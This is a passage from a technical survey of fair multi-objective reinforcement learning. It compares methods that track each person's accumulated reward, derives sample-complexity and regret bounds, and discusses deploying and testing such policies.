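At the solution, μ is the rate at which H rises with each average. If we measure the welfare of expected returns with logarithms, two people who average 8 and 2 have weights of 1/8 and 1/2, so an extra unit for the second person counts four times as much. Under expected welfare, H is the sum of the averages, so the weights are fixed. The running totals then affect how much a unit of reward counts only through the payments.

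The printed algorithm favours gambles in random environments. The formula for e uses the average forecast over all possible next states, but the program uses only the recorded next state and then applies the maximum to that noisy number. Suppose β is 0.1, a safe action always has e = 0.2, and a gamble has e = 1 or −1 with equal probability. The safe action gets a weight of 3. The gamble gets 11 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, an average of 5.5, but its weight should be 1 because its average e is 0. If both actions are equally common in the data, the network chooses the gamble 65% of the time instead of 25%. None of the test environments, as Kim and colleagues describe them, contains a gamble of this kind.

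### When the data contain few examples of a total

AETDICE can only reweight decisions that are in the data, so its theory assumes that the data include every action in every augmented state the agent could reach. Kim and colleagues point out that this is stricter than the usual requirement to cover every state and action.

Suppose the recordings of the two-round example come from an agent that always pays the same person twice. Both payments occur equally often in round two, so the data meet the usual requirement. But in that round, every payment to the first person follows a total of (4, 0), and every payment to the second follows (0, 4). The data contain no example of evening out the rewards, and no choice of weights can create one. The policy then depends on the network's outputs for situations that are absent from the data.

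Kim and colleagues suggest starting some recorded episodes with totals above zero. Since the totals don't affect how the environment behaves, a designer could also change them after recording. For example, if the agent rewarded the first person twice in an episode, adding (−4, 4) to all its totals turns the second round into an example of rewarding the first person when the totals are (0, 4). In their experiments, Kim and colleagues use each recorded state to train the forecasts for every time step, but leave the totals as recorded.

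Kim and colleagues also deliberately varied their data. For a taxi task based on Fan and colleagues', they switched between policies with different goals during each episode, which produced many combinations of totals. Ordinary records might contain far fewer. Even with this varied data, AETDICE needed much smaller values of β than similar methods do with a single objective, because a recorded episode that is good for one goal can be bad for another. Kim and colleagues expect coverage to be harder to achieve with more objectives.

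### What AETDICE learned

The taxi had 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. The policy trained for expected welfare served both groups in every episode. The policy trained for the welfare of expected returns served only one group per episode, and which group it served varied. In one situation, halfway through an episode and after three rides for the first group, the expected-welfare policy switched to the second group, while the other policy kept serving the first. A policy trained with b = 0.45 sometimes switched and sometimes stayed with the first group.

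In a second task, an agent moves through a maze with three goals and earns reward for staying near each of them. The table shows averages over three runs. The columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Training method | Expected welfare | b = 0.5 | Welfare of expected returns | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AETDICE, expected welfare | 6.79 | 11.76 | 10.15 | 86 |
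| AETDICE, b = 0.5 | 4.72 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 120 |
| AETDICE, welfare of expected returns | −0.19 | 11.43 | 12.81 | 214 |
| Implicit Q-learning with totals | 7.20 | 12.03 | 10.17 | 87 |

Fairness within every episode cut total reward here by about 60% compared with fairness on average, presumably because the agent spent much of each episode travelling between goals.

The last row shows implicit Q-learning, an existing offline method that Kim and colleagues ran on the augmented state with rewards given at each step. It had the highest expected welfare with three goals and scored slightly below AETDICE with two (6.56 against 6.67). A designer who wants expected welfare may therefore not need the more complex AETDICE, which is useful mainly when H is nonlinear.

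Results for a simulated four-legged robot fit this pattern. Its two objectives were to move in perpendicular directions, and F was an exponential, which favours committing to one direction per episode. When H was the sum of the averages, implicit Q-learning scored 1,251 and AETDICE, trained for the same objective, scored 1,067. When H was a sum of logarithms, AETDICE scored highest, with 13.69, while the best policy trained on a weighted sum scored 13.05. AETDICE chose one direction in 67% of episodes and the other in 33%.

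The comparisons with weighted sums may overstate AETDICE's advantage. In the three-goal maze, the AETDICE policy trained for the welfare of expected returns had a total reward of 214, while no policy trained on a weighted sum exceeded 203. A policy that maximises total reward should have had the highest total, so either the weights were unsuitable or training fell short of the optimum.

### Several agents that share the work

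If several agents serve the same people, each one must know something about what the others have given out. Chouaki and colleagues studied this in their household delivery task, using three agents and three types of household, with expected Nash welfare as the goal. In their method, Dec-EUPG, each agent runs its own copy of EUPG and treats the others as part of the environment. All the agents learn from the Nash welfare of the whole fleet's deliveries.

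In the first version, each agent sees its own past observations and how much each type of household has received from the whole fleet. Agents in the field often can't get these fleet-wide totals, so in the second version each agent sees only the totals from its own deliveries.

Chouaki and colleagues compared both versions of Dec-EUPG with a single EUPG agent that controls the whole fleet, and with three ordinary agents that each serve one type of household. They report, without giving numbers, that Dec-EUPG was as fair as the single EUPG agent and did better than the three ordinary agents. The version with local totals was as fair as the one with global totals, and more efficient.

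That last result can't hold in general. If one agent makes the first payment in the two-round example and another makes the second, the second agent's own totals are (0, 0) no matter who received the first payment. Unless it can observe that payment, it has to guess whom to pay, and expected max-min welfare falls from 4 to 2. In the delivery task, agents may have inferred enough from what they observed, and local totals may have been easier to learn from. The local version also requires the designer to work out which agent earned each reward, which isn't always possible.

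Dec-EUPG's printed update multiplies each action's term by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps taken. The reward totals already include the discount, so this factor doesn't belong in the gradient of expected welfare. It makes the agents learn more slowly from later decisions.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Objective | Added to the input | Where W enters | Most objectives tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
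| EUPG | Expected welfare | Totals and time step | Score for the whole episode | 4 |
| MOCAC | Expected welfare | Totals | Each point of the predicted distribution | 2 (in the rerun) |
| MOUAC | Expected welfare | Totals | Final score and critic's prediction | 2 |
| Implicit Q-learning with totals | Expected welfare | Totals and time step | Payment at each step | 3 |
| AETDICE | Either kind of average, or in between | Totals and time step | Payments (F) and weights μ (H) | 3 |
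| Dec-EUPG | Expected Nash welfare | Global or local totals, past observations | Score for the whole episode | 3 |

MOCAC's grid would make large groups impractical. EUPG and MOUAC need only one extra input per person, so they have no such built-in limit, but their small tests don't show how well they would work for ten or twenty people. With that many, the agent may seldom encounter the same combination of totals twice, and the network would have to estimate the value of most combinations from similar ones.

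## Estimating how much experience is needed

Experience here means the number of actions the agent has to try in the environment, not the computation it does with the results. Adding running totals to the state can multiply the number of table entries by millions, but the agent doesn't need millions of times more experience, because it already knows how the totals change and only has to learn how the environment behaves.

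Suppose a taxi leaves A and arrives in B. Where it arrives doesn't depend on how much reward each person has received so far. The agent can therefore use this one observed transition and the rule R + γᵏ · r to work out how the same drive would change any other totals at any other step.

In the taxi environment with five queues, suppose the state records the taxi's position on the 15×15 grid and which queue's passenger, if any, is on board. That makes 225 · 6 = 1,350 states. Nothing is random, so the agent learns everything about the environment by trying each action once in each state. With at most 20 deliveries and 100 steps, a table that also covers each queue's accumulated reward and the time would have about 7 billion augmented states.

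### How errors in the model affect welfare

In a random environment, the agent has to try each action many times to estimate the probabilities of the next states. The total variation distance measures the error of such an estimate as the largest difference between the estimated and true probabilities of any set of next states. If two next states each have a true probability of 0.5 and the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

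Suppose this distance is at most η for every state and action, the rewards are known and not random, and W always lies between 0 and M. Then for any policy, the expected welfare calculated from the estimates is off by at most

M · T · η

We can see why by imagining the policy running side by side in the true and estimated environments. As long as the two runs have the same history, the policy chooses the same action in both. The two next-state distributions overlap by at least 1 − η, which lets us draw the next states so that they differ with probability at most η. Over T steps, the chance that the runs ever separate is at most Tη. Everyone's totals, and therefore the welfare, are the same in both runs unless they separate, in which case the two welfares differ by at most M.

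This argument does not depend on the number of possible totals, and the number of people matters only through M. If rewards are between 0 and 1, M is at most T for max-min welfare, Gini welfare with weights that sum to 1, and Nash welfare defined as a geometric mean.

An agent that plans with the estimates chooses the policy that looks best. The estimates may overrate that policy by up to MTη and underrate the truly best one by as much, so the agent loses at most 2MTη, plus any error from rounding the totals.

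A standard concentration inequality gives the number of tries. If each action has at most m possible next states and the designer accepts a probability q of failure, it is enough to try every action in every state

N = [m · ln 2 + ln(|S| · |A|/q)] / (2η²)

times. For example, take ten-step episodes, four possible next states, 1,000 combinations of state and action, and a 5% chance of failure. To get within 10% of M of the best welfare, the agent needs η = 0.005, or about 250,000 tries of each combination. That is a lot for such a small problem, because the guarantee covers the case where the errors at every step push welfare the same way. In practice many of them should cancel out. But the figure is the same for two people as for 20.

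### When the rewards are random

If the rewards are also random, the agent must learn the joint probabilities of next states and reward vectors. Averages are not enough, as Fan and colleagues showed with their lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each of n people may or may not receive a reward, there are 2ⁿ possible reward vectors (about a million for 20 people), so m in the formula can grow exponentially with n.

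The agent needs fewer tries than this because it doesn't have to learn all of those probabilities. To choose well, it needs a good estimate of the average of V(s′, R + γᵏ · r, t − 1) for each action, where V is the best achievable welfare. Each set of totals has its own average, but the number of tries needed to estimate them all accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of averages. With five people and 100 steps, the 10.5 billion sets of totals add only about 23 to that logarithm, and ten people would add about 46. The number of tries that guarantees accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to n. The simplest version of this argument requires more tries in long episodes, since its bound has T⁴ where the previous one has T².

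*Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process and Learning under General Utility Functions* (2023) studies the one-person version of this problem, where, for instance, an investor cares about risk as well as average return. It also adds the cumulative reward to the state, restricts that reward to a grid of values, and lets the agent learn in an unknown environment.

### Where the exponent in the RAEE theorem comes from

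Peng and colleagues present a theorem about learning and planning together. Their algorithm, RAEE ("reward-aware explore or exploit"), extends E3, a classical single-reward algorithm, and uses RAVI as its planner.

1. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and records what happens.
2. Once it has visited a state often enough to have accurate estimates, it counts the state as known.
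3. When it reaches a known state, it runs RAVI on a model of the known states. The model merges all the others into a single state that the agent can never leave.
4. If the resulting policy is close enough to the best achievable welfare, the agent stops. If not, it heads for an unknown state as quickly as possible and goes back to exploring.

By the theorem, RAEE finds a policy within ε of the best with high probability. The theorem gives one bound for both the number of actions and the computation time, which is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T and 1/ε, and exponential in the number of people, n. For the usual welfare functions, though, the agent doesn't need exponentially many actions. The exponential factor comes from the computation in RAVI, which has to fill in a grid of about (T/α)ⁿ sets of totals.

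Exploring doesn't reintroduce the exponent. Suppose the best plan that stays within the known states falls short of the best achievable welfare by more than ε. An episode that never leaves the known states gets the same welfare in the model as in reality, and any other episode loses at most M. The best policy must therefore leave the known states in more than a fraction ε/M of episodes. A policy designed to reach unknown states does so at least as often. With M = 100 and ε = 5, the agent needs at most about 20 episodes, on average, for each new visit. It can ignore the totals during this search, because reaching unknown states is an ordinary problem with one reward.

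RAEE takes the best achievable welfare as an input, and a designer seldom knows this value in advance. Peng and colleagues didn't test RAEE. They note that their test environments are deterministic, which makes learning them less interesting.

### Replaying experience with other totals

Ordinary Q-learning on the augmented state does not build a model. After each step it updates only the entry for the current state, totals, time and action. If the agent later reaches the same environment state with different totals, it has to learn the action's value from scratch, even though it has already seen what the action does. Some totals may also come up very rarely, and the agent can't choose to start an episode with them.

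A simple remedy is to replay each transition with different accumulated totals. In the two-round example with max-min welfare, suppose the agent rewards the first person twice and ends at (8, 0). From the second step, it learns that rewarding the first person is worth 0 when the totals are (4, 0). Replaying that step with totals of (0, 4) gives a final result of (4, 4), so the agent also learns that the same action is worth 4 at those totals, even though it has never reached them.

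These updates are valid for Q-learning because it can learn from an action regardless of why the agent took it. If the agent replays every transition with every set of totals and every time step, the amount of experience it needs no longer grows with the size of the grid the way it does with ordinary Q-learning, but the agent needs more computation. A designer can limit this computation by replaying each transition with only a few sets of totals, preferably ones the agent is likely to meet.

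Policy-gradient methods such as EUPG can't use replay so directly. Their updates assume that the current policy chose the action given the totals in the input, and it might have chosen differently with other totals. The designer would have to correct for the difference in action probabilities. This also applies to PPO, so Kumar and Yeoh would have needed this correction, or a different learning algorithm, to try replay on their agent with full totals.

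Replay gives wrong results if the totals affect the environment. For example, a customer who has received few deliveries may cancel their account, so a transition recorded with a satisfied customer is weak evidence of what would happen with a neglected one.

Alamdari and colleagues use counterfactual experiences of this kind in an algorithm called FairQCM. In their running example, an agent hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, one at a time. If its memory is the number each child has received, there are 2,600 possible memories with at least one doughnut left. When the agent gives a doughnut to the first child, it can apply what it observes to all 2,600. They report that FairQCM learned fair policies from fewer samples than agents that received the whole history as input or used a neural network with its own memory. The whole history is a poor input here because it separates cases that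 have the same totals and need the same action.

### Checking fairness before the end

Alamdari and colleagues' framework also covers fairness during an episode. The designer specifies how to measure each person's status, when to check it, and how to combine the results into one score. Long-term fairness is checked only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, anytime fairness at every step, and bounded fairness when some event occurs, such as the agent handing out another dozen doughnuts.

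The two plans in the vaccine example end with equal totals, but a score that checks the totals every month can tell them apart. If the score is the smaller of the two countries' totals at the end of each month, averaged over the months, the plan that supplies country A first gets 15,000 and the plan that supplies both countries every month gets 25,000.

To maximise this score, the agent needs only the totals and the time, and the designer can reward it at each check. If the score were the worst result of any check, the agent would also have to store the lowest result so far. Replay would still work, because the agent can also calculate how that number changes. The limit of MTη would still apply if the final score lies between 0 and M, because the side-by-side argument works for any score that depends only on the history.

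### Regret when the goal is the welfare of expected returns

The best-known bounds for several fairness measures concern the other objective. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) measure regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one over K episodes. Before each episode, their algorithm picks the most optimistic transition probabilities that are plausible given the data so far, then follows the best policy for them. This makes the agent explore, because actions it has seldom tried can still plausibly be very good.

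Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

- T² · |S| · √(|A| · K) for max-min and Gini welfare,
- n · Tⁿ⁺¹ · |S| · √(|A| · K) for Nash welfare.

The second bound is exponential in the number of people, while the first doesn't depend on it. The main reason is that Mandal and Gan define Nash welfare as the product of the n people's expected returns, without taking the nth root. If each return can be as high as T, the product can be as high as Tⁿ. With five people and 100 steps, that is 10 billion, while max-min welfare can't exceed 100. Running totals can't explain the difference, since these agents don't have any.

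The exponent enters their proof in the same way. A small error in one person's return can make the product wrong by up to Tⁿ⁻¹ times as much, because the other returns multiply the error. As a fraction of the highest possible welfare, the regret is at most n · T · |S| · √(|A| · K) for Nash welfare and T · |S| · √(|A| · K) for the other two, so the bounds then differ only by a factor of n.

Mandal and Gan also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order n · (T/2)ⁿ · √(|S| · |A| · K) for the product. Their proof uses an environment where everyone receives the same rewards and the agent has to find one action that is slightly better than the rest. If the score were the geometric mean, it would equal each person's return, so this example would be no harder with 20 people than with one.

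They argue for Nash welfare by proposing four axioms for a fairness measure and proving that only Nash welfare satisfies all four, up to an increasing transformation. Taking the nth root is such a transformation, so the axioms support the product and its nth root equally.

Even with the root, the welfare of expected returns can be hard to estimate, because the geometric mean is so steep near zero. Suppose a policy always gives 1 to nine people, but gives 1 to the tenth in only one episode out of 1,024. The expected returns have a geometric mean of 0.5. After 100 episodes, the tenth person has probably received nothing, so the estimate is probably 0. With n people, the same problem can arise with an event of probability 1/2ⁿ, so scoring a policy correctly can take exponentially many episodes in n. Learning a good policy may take fewer, since the agent can mix several promising actions without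 knowing which of them helps the tenth person. Expected Nash welfare avoids this problem because the policy's true score is then 1/1,024, so an estimate of 0 is almost right.

Experience and computation can also grow at different rates under Gini welfare. The regret bound doesn't depend on n, but Mandal and Gan's planner takes n^O(n) time because it includes a constraint for each of the n! ways of assigning the weights to people. That growth is probably avoidable, because Gini welfare can also be written as a weighted sum of the lowest return, the sum of the two lowest, and so on, and a linear program can express those sums with about n² constraints.

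Mandal and Gan give a tighter bound for people who return in every episode. It compares the best policy with the smallest total anyone receives over all K episodes, so the agent may favour one person in one episode and another in the next. The regret is then at most about T · |S| · √(|A| · K), which is smaller by a factor of T, provided n isn't too large compared with the number of states.

### Policy gradients and biased weights

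Planning with a model is impractical when there are very many states, so *Joint Optimization of Concave Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* studies policy gradients for concave functions of expected returns. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) report in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier guarantees for such methods required on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to reach an error of ε, and they reduce this to 1/ε². Making the error ten times smaller then requires about 100 times as many samples, rather than 10,000 times as many.

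The gradient of W(E[G]) is hard to estimate because it is a weighted sum of the gradients of each person's expected return, and the weights depend on the expected returns themselves. When W is the sum of logarithms, a person with an expected return of 2 has a weight of 1/2. If the agent estimates that return from one episode and gets 1 or 3 with equal probability, the estimate is correct on average, but the weight computed from it is 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3 instead of 1/2.

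Larger batches of episodes reduce this bias, but in general only in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of episodes in the batch. Keeping it below ε takes about 1/ε² episodes for every update of the policy. Ganesh and Aggarwal get the same low bias more cheaply. They start with a weight estimated from one episode and add a random correction:

1. Pick a level j with probability 1/2ʲ and run 2ʲ episodes.
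2. Estimate the weight from all of these episodes and from the first half of them, and subtract the second estimate from the first.
3. Multiply the difference by 2ʲ, which makes up for how seldom the agent picks level j.

If the chosen level would need more than a set maximum number of episodes, the agent skips the correction. On average, the differences at successive levels cancel in the same way as the step-by-step rewards for welfare, leaving only the weight from the largest batch. Each level adds 2ʲ/2ʲ = 1 episode to the average number per update, so the agent needs only about ten episodes per update, on average, to get the same bias as a 1,024-episode batch.

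The correction is unnecessary if the weights vary smoothly enough. The bias then falls in proportion to 1/B, and ordinary batches also achieve a sample complexity of 1/ε².

Neither theorem covers max-min or Gini welfare, because both theorems require weights that change gradually, and the weights in these objectives jump when two people swap places in the ranking. Nash welfare and the sum of logarithms qualify only if everyone's expected return stays above some positive minimum. The theorems also assume that every possible change to the policy's parameters noticeably affects its actions, which can fail as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

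Expected welfare doesn't have this bias, because EUPG applies W to the actual returns of each episode and doesn't need to estimate the average returns.

The next table gives the guarantees in a common notation, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For Mandal and Gan, K is large enough to reduce the average regret per episode to ε.

| Guarantee | Objective | Experience needed | Growth with the number of people |
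|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated model, known rewards | Expected welfare | S²AM²T²/ε² tries | Only through M |
| RAEE | Expected welfare | Polynomial in S, A, T and 1/ε | Exponential in the theorem, because it includes planning |
| Mandal and Gan, max-min or Gini | Welfare of expected returns | S²AT⁴/ε² episodes | None |
| Mandal and Gan, product | Welfare of expected returns | n²S²AT²ⁿ⁺²/ε² episodes | Exponential, mostly because of the product's scale |
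| Ganesh and Aggarwal | Welfare of expected returns, smooth W | 1/ε² steps | Polynomial if the slopes of W stay bounded |

The first row is for an agent that can try any action in any state at any time, as in a simulator. The other rows also count the experience needed to reach each state, although Ganesh and Aggarwal's figure omits how the constants depend on the environment.

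## Running and checking the policy after training

Once an ordinary agent has finished training, its designer can switch off the reward signal, because the policy needs only the current state to choose an action. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent can press a button to see its rewards, but is penalized while the display is on. Under the best policy, the agent goes straight to the rewarding cell without pressing the button and collects a reward it never observes.

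Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy using running totals needs each person's reward to be measured for as long as it runs, even if the agent has stopped learning, because otherwise the totals go out of date. They say earlier research on augmented states overlooked this.

### Where rewards are cheap to measure and where they are not

Rewards are easy to measure after training in video games, simulators and online trading, because the software that calculated them during training is still available. Sometimes the agent can keep count itself. In a simulation by Alamdari and colleagues, a shop bakes one doughnut per step, and the agent chooses which of five customers it is for. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut for an absent customer is wasted. The agent sees who is at the counter, so it always knows how many doughnuts each customer has received.

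Many digital services already keep such records. Slurm, which schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, gives lower priority to users who have consumed more than their share. It takes the usage figures from an accounting database, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*. Slurm's formula is written by hand, but a learned policy could use the same database.

Running totals are harder to keep on robots. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learned to fold clothing, open doors and handle fluids by acting on camera images, but whose rewards took extra equipment to calculate, such as thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers. An ordinary policy needs that equipment only during training, but a policy with running totals also needs it in every home or factory where the robot works, and can't continue as trained if the equipment fails. The same problem arises when a robot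 learns in a simulator that calculates rewards from internal variables, because the real robot may have no way to measure them.

Rewards that arrive late cause similar trouble, though Vamplew and Foale don't discuss them. In a lending simulation, Alamdari and colleagues count the loans each group has received, which a bank knows at once. If the designer cared instead about whether the loans left people better off, it might take years to find out. Until a reward arrives, the agent has to act without observing it. The designer may therefore prefer to count what the agent hands out, even if that is a cruder measure of how people fare.

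### Using a model of the rewards

Vamplew and Foale suggest replacing missing measurements with a reward model, which predicts the reward vector from the state, the action and the next state. The designer can train this model on real rewards recorded while the agent was learning. This is easier than inferring rewards from human preferences, but the recordings must cover the situations the agent will meet. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that having to observe the reward for every state and action limits where such models are useful.

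A model can also mislead the agent even when it is accurate on average. In Vamplew and Foale's extended two-round example, which uses max-min welfare, the model can't distinguish the gamble's two outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), so it predicts their average, (2, 2).

| Rewards in training | Rewards when running | Choice in round one | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Gamble | 4 |
| Real | Modelled | Gamble | 2 |
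| Modelled | Modelled | Safe option | 3 |

In the second row, the agent gambles because it learned that it could even out the rewards afterwards. It then sees totals of (2, 2), which never came up in training, and it rewards the wrong person half the time, whichever one it picks. In the third row, the agent takes the safe (3, 3), and a policy planned from average rewards would do the same.

Vamplew and Foale conclude that if real rewards won't be available later, the designer should train the agent on the model instead. This works in their example but not in general, because a model that predicts averages also gives the wrong score. Suppose the agent has a third choice after gambling, which gives a reward of (2, 2). The model predicts that the gamble followed by this choice ends at (4, 4), which beats the safe option. It actually ends at (6, 2) or (2, 6), with a minimum of 2.

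The remedy is to give the agent modelled totals as input during training but score each episode on its real rewards. The agent then learns that gambling is worth only 2 and takes the safe option. Vamplew and Foale suggest a similar approach, which treats the real totals as "privileged information" that helps an agent learn but won't be available to it later.

The choice between training on real rewards and training on modelled ones depends on whether the state, action and next state determine the reward. If they do, an accurate model produces the same totals as real measurements, so a policy trained on real rewards can run with modelled ones. If they don't, the agent should train with the modelled totals it will later see. Even then, a modelled total of (2, 2) looks the same whether both people certainly have 2 or one has 4 and the other 0, with equal odds of which is which. A network with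 its own memory of past states and actions could learn to tell these cases apart.

When the objective is the welfare of expected returns, Vamplew and Foale repeat an earlier proposal that the agent add up average rewards from a model, even when it can observe the real rewards. This can hurt an agent that isn't allowed to randomise. In the original two-round example, such an agent would see (2, 2) every time, so it would do no better than a deterministic agent without totals.

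### When the totals go back to zero

An agent that runs for months needs a rule for when to reset each person's accumulated reward to zero. Suppose welfare is the minimum of two people's totals. Day one gives them rewards of (4, 0), and on day two the agent can choose (0, 4) or (3, 3).

| Choice on day two | Minimum with totals carried over | Minimum with a daily reset |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |
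| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |

If the totals carry over, the agent chooses (0, 4) and both people end with 4. If the totals reset daily, it chooses (3, 3) and they end with 7 and 3. Carrying the totals over gives both people the same reward across the two days, but their combined reward is 2 units lower. The two rules lead to different choices partly because the objective is max-min welfare. With Nash welfare, the agent chooses (3, 3) under either rule. The same is true with Gini welfare unless the worse-off person's weight is above 0.75.

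Frequent resets can let one person fall behind repeatedly. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) describes three people who each put one unit of a resource into a shared pool every round. Two of them want 2 units each round, and the third wants nothing for two rounds and then 6. All three want 6 units overall, but dividing each round's pool by max-min without memory gives them 4, 4 and 1. With totals carried over, the third person would get the whole pool in the last round, and everyone would end with 3. *Karma* (2023) reports that, without memory, the gap between users with the same average demand can grow in proportion to the number of users.

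Carrying totals over also gives people a reason to misreport. In the two-day example, if the first person hides the 4 they received on day one, the recorded totals are (0, 0), so the agent chooses (3, 3) and that person gets 3 on day two instead of nothing. With a daily reset, hiding the first day's reward would not change the second day's choice. Zahedi and Freeman note the same contrast when people report how much they want. People have no reason to lie if max-min divides each round separately, but they do if it uses cumulative totals.

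A designer can use both sets of totals to reward fairness within each day and overall. If the score is the final minimum plus c times each day's minimum, (0, 4) scores 4 and (3, 3) scores 3 + 3c, so the agent chooses (3, 3) when c is above 1/3.

How fair a division can be, both each day and over time, depends on the problem. *Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) studies indivisible goods when the planner knows in advance which goods will arrive each day. With two people, the planner can always divide the goods so that neither person prefers the other's share once one item is removed from it, both for each day's goods and for everything handed out so far. With more people, it can be impossible to guarantee this for everything handed out so far, even without requiring it for each day's goods.

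Slurm lets administrators clear past usage daily, weekly, monthly, quarterly or yearly. By default, it instead uses a form of past-discounting that halves the weight of past usage every seven days, so usage from four weeks ago has a sixteenth of its original weight. SchedMD recommends this decay over resets because hard limits can leave a cluster with nothing running.

Alamdari and colleagues tested another rule, which resets all totals to zero whenever they are equal. Nobody loses a claim this way. Without discounting, the reset doesn't change the best action under max-min or Gini welfare, where only the gaps between people matter, but it can change the best action under Nash welfare.

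The agent should train with the same rule it will run under. An agent trained on one-day episodes has not encountered a week's totals in training, and it has learned to act as if nothing after the end of the day matters.

### People who join or leave

Anyone who joins later needs a starting total. In Kumar and Yeoh's example of Bob joining Alice, suppose Alice has 10 when Bob arrives and the agent hands out one unit per step. If Bob starts at 0, the amount he has actually received, he gets every unit for the first ten steps. If he starts at 10, the agent can alternate between them. In a larger group, a newcomer could start at the lowest current total, which ties them with the worst-off person, or at the average, which gives priority to anyone below the average.

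*Sequential Online Chore Division for Autonomous Vehicle Convoy Formation* (2021) takes another approach, calculating each vehicle's fair share of a chore separately for each stretch of time, according to which vehicles are present. If rewards were divided this way, Alice's fair share would be everything while she is alone and half after Bob arrives. The agent would then track each person's balance, which is how far they are above or below their fair share. Both balances would be 0 when Bob arrives, so he would need no special starting total. Balances can be negative, which rules out Nash welfare but not max-min or Gini welfare.

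No rule is likely to satisfy everyone. *Dynamic Fair Division Problem with General Valuations* (2018) cites a proof that when people arrive one at a time, it may be impossible to give everyone a proportional share, or to ensure that nobody envies anyone else.

Departures can distort the objective. Suppose three people have totals of 2, 5 and 5 under max-min welfare, and the first one leaves. If the agent keeps that person's total, the minimum stays at 2 whatever it does for the others, so it has no reason to treat them fairly. If it drops the total, the minimum rises to 5. An agent rewarded for the change in welfare at each step would then receive 3 for the departure, and could learn to drive away the worst-off person. The designer can remove this reward by calculating welfare before and after each step for the same group of people, but this doesn't penalise the agent for causing a departure.

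### Errors that build up

Small measurement errors can add up to large errors in the totals. Suppose a reward model overestimates one person's reward by 0.05 per step. After 1,000 steps, that person's recorded total is 50 too high. An agent that keeps the recorded totals equal will therefore leave that person's true total 50 behind the others. Independent errors that average zero do less harm. If their standard deviation is 0.5 per step, the total is typically off by about 16 after 1,000 steps.

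Past-discounting limits the effect of this bias, as it does with rounding errors. With a factor of 0.99, the same bias of 0.05 shifts the total by at most 5. The designer can also measure everyone's real total from time to time and correct the record. If a sensor fails, recording the missing rewards as zero can make the agent overcompensate, because a person who normally receives 0.5 per step would appear to fall 50 behind during an outage of 100 steps. Using the model's average for the missing steps avoids most of this error.

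### Checks on a trained policy

A designer can test whether the policy uses the totals by setting them to zero and checking whether its actions change. If they never do, the policy doesn't use the totals, as would happen under the action rule that Yu and colleagues printed. But a change in actions doesn't show that the policy uses the totals correctly, since its training may not have included totals of zero late in an episode.

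Swapping two people's totals is more informative. In round two of the two-round example, the policy should then reward the other person. This matches what Zahedi and Freeman call anonymity, meaning that when people swap places, their allocations swap too. The designer should also swap everything else in the state that belongs to those two people. Otherwise, a policy may be right to keep the same action because one person is much harder to serve.

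The test results should include expected welfare, the welfare of expected returns and the worst-off person's return in each episode. In the two-round example, the welfare of expected returns is the same for an agent that evens out the rewards and one that tosses a coin. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) noted that every existing metric for algorithms that learn several policies at once was designed for the welfare of expected returns, so a standard benchmark score may miss this difference. The designer needs to save each episode's returns because averages don't show the difference either. The returns should also come from real measurements. In the example with the third choice, using a reward model would give a welfare of 4 for a policy that really achieves 2.

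The policy needs a separate test on totals that were rare in training. The designer can set these totals by hand, for example by putting one person 30 units behind, as might happen after a long outage, and then check that the agent helps that person catch up. This test is still necessary if training replayed experience with other totals, because those totals may be close to the real ones. In Alamdari and colleagues' doughnut experiment with a neural network, they were only one or two doughnuts higher per customer. In a small environment, the designer can also compare the policy's choices with the exact solution from RAVI.

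The last comparison is with the best state-only policy, which the designer has to train separately because removing the totals from a trained policy exaggerates their value. In the extended example, removing them lowers welfare by 2, but the best state-only policy scores only 1 less than the policy with totals. Training a version that receives the time step but not the totals is also worthwhile. If it does as well as the full policy, the designer can use it instead and stop measuring rewards once training ends.
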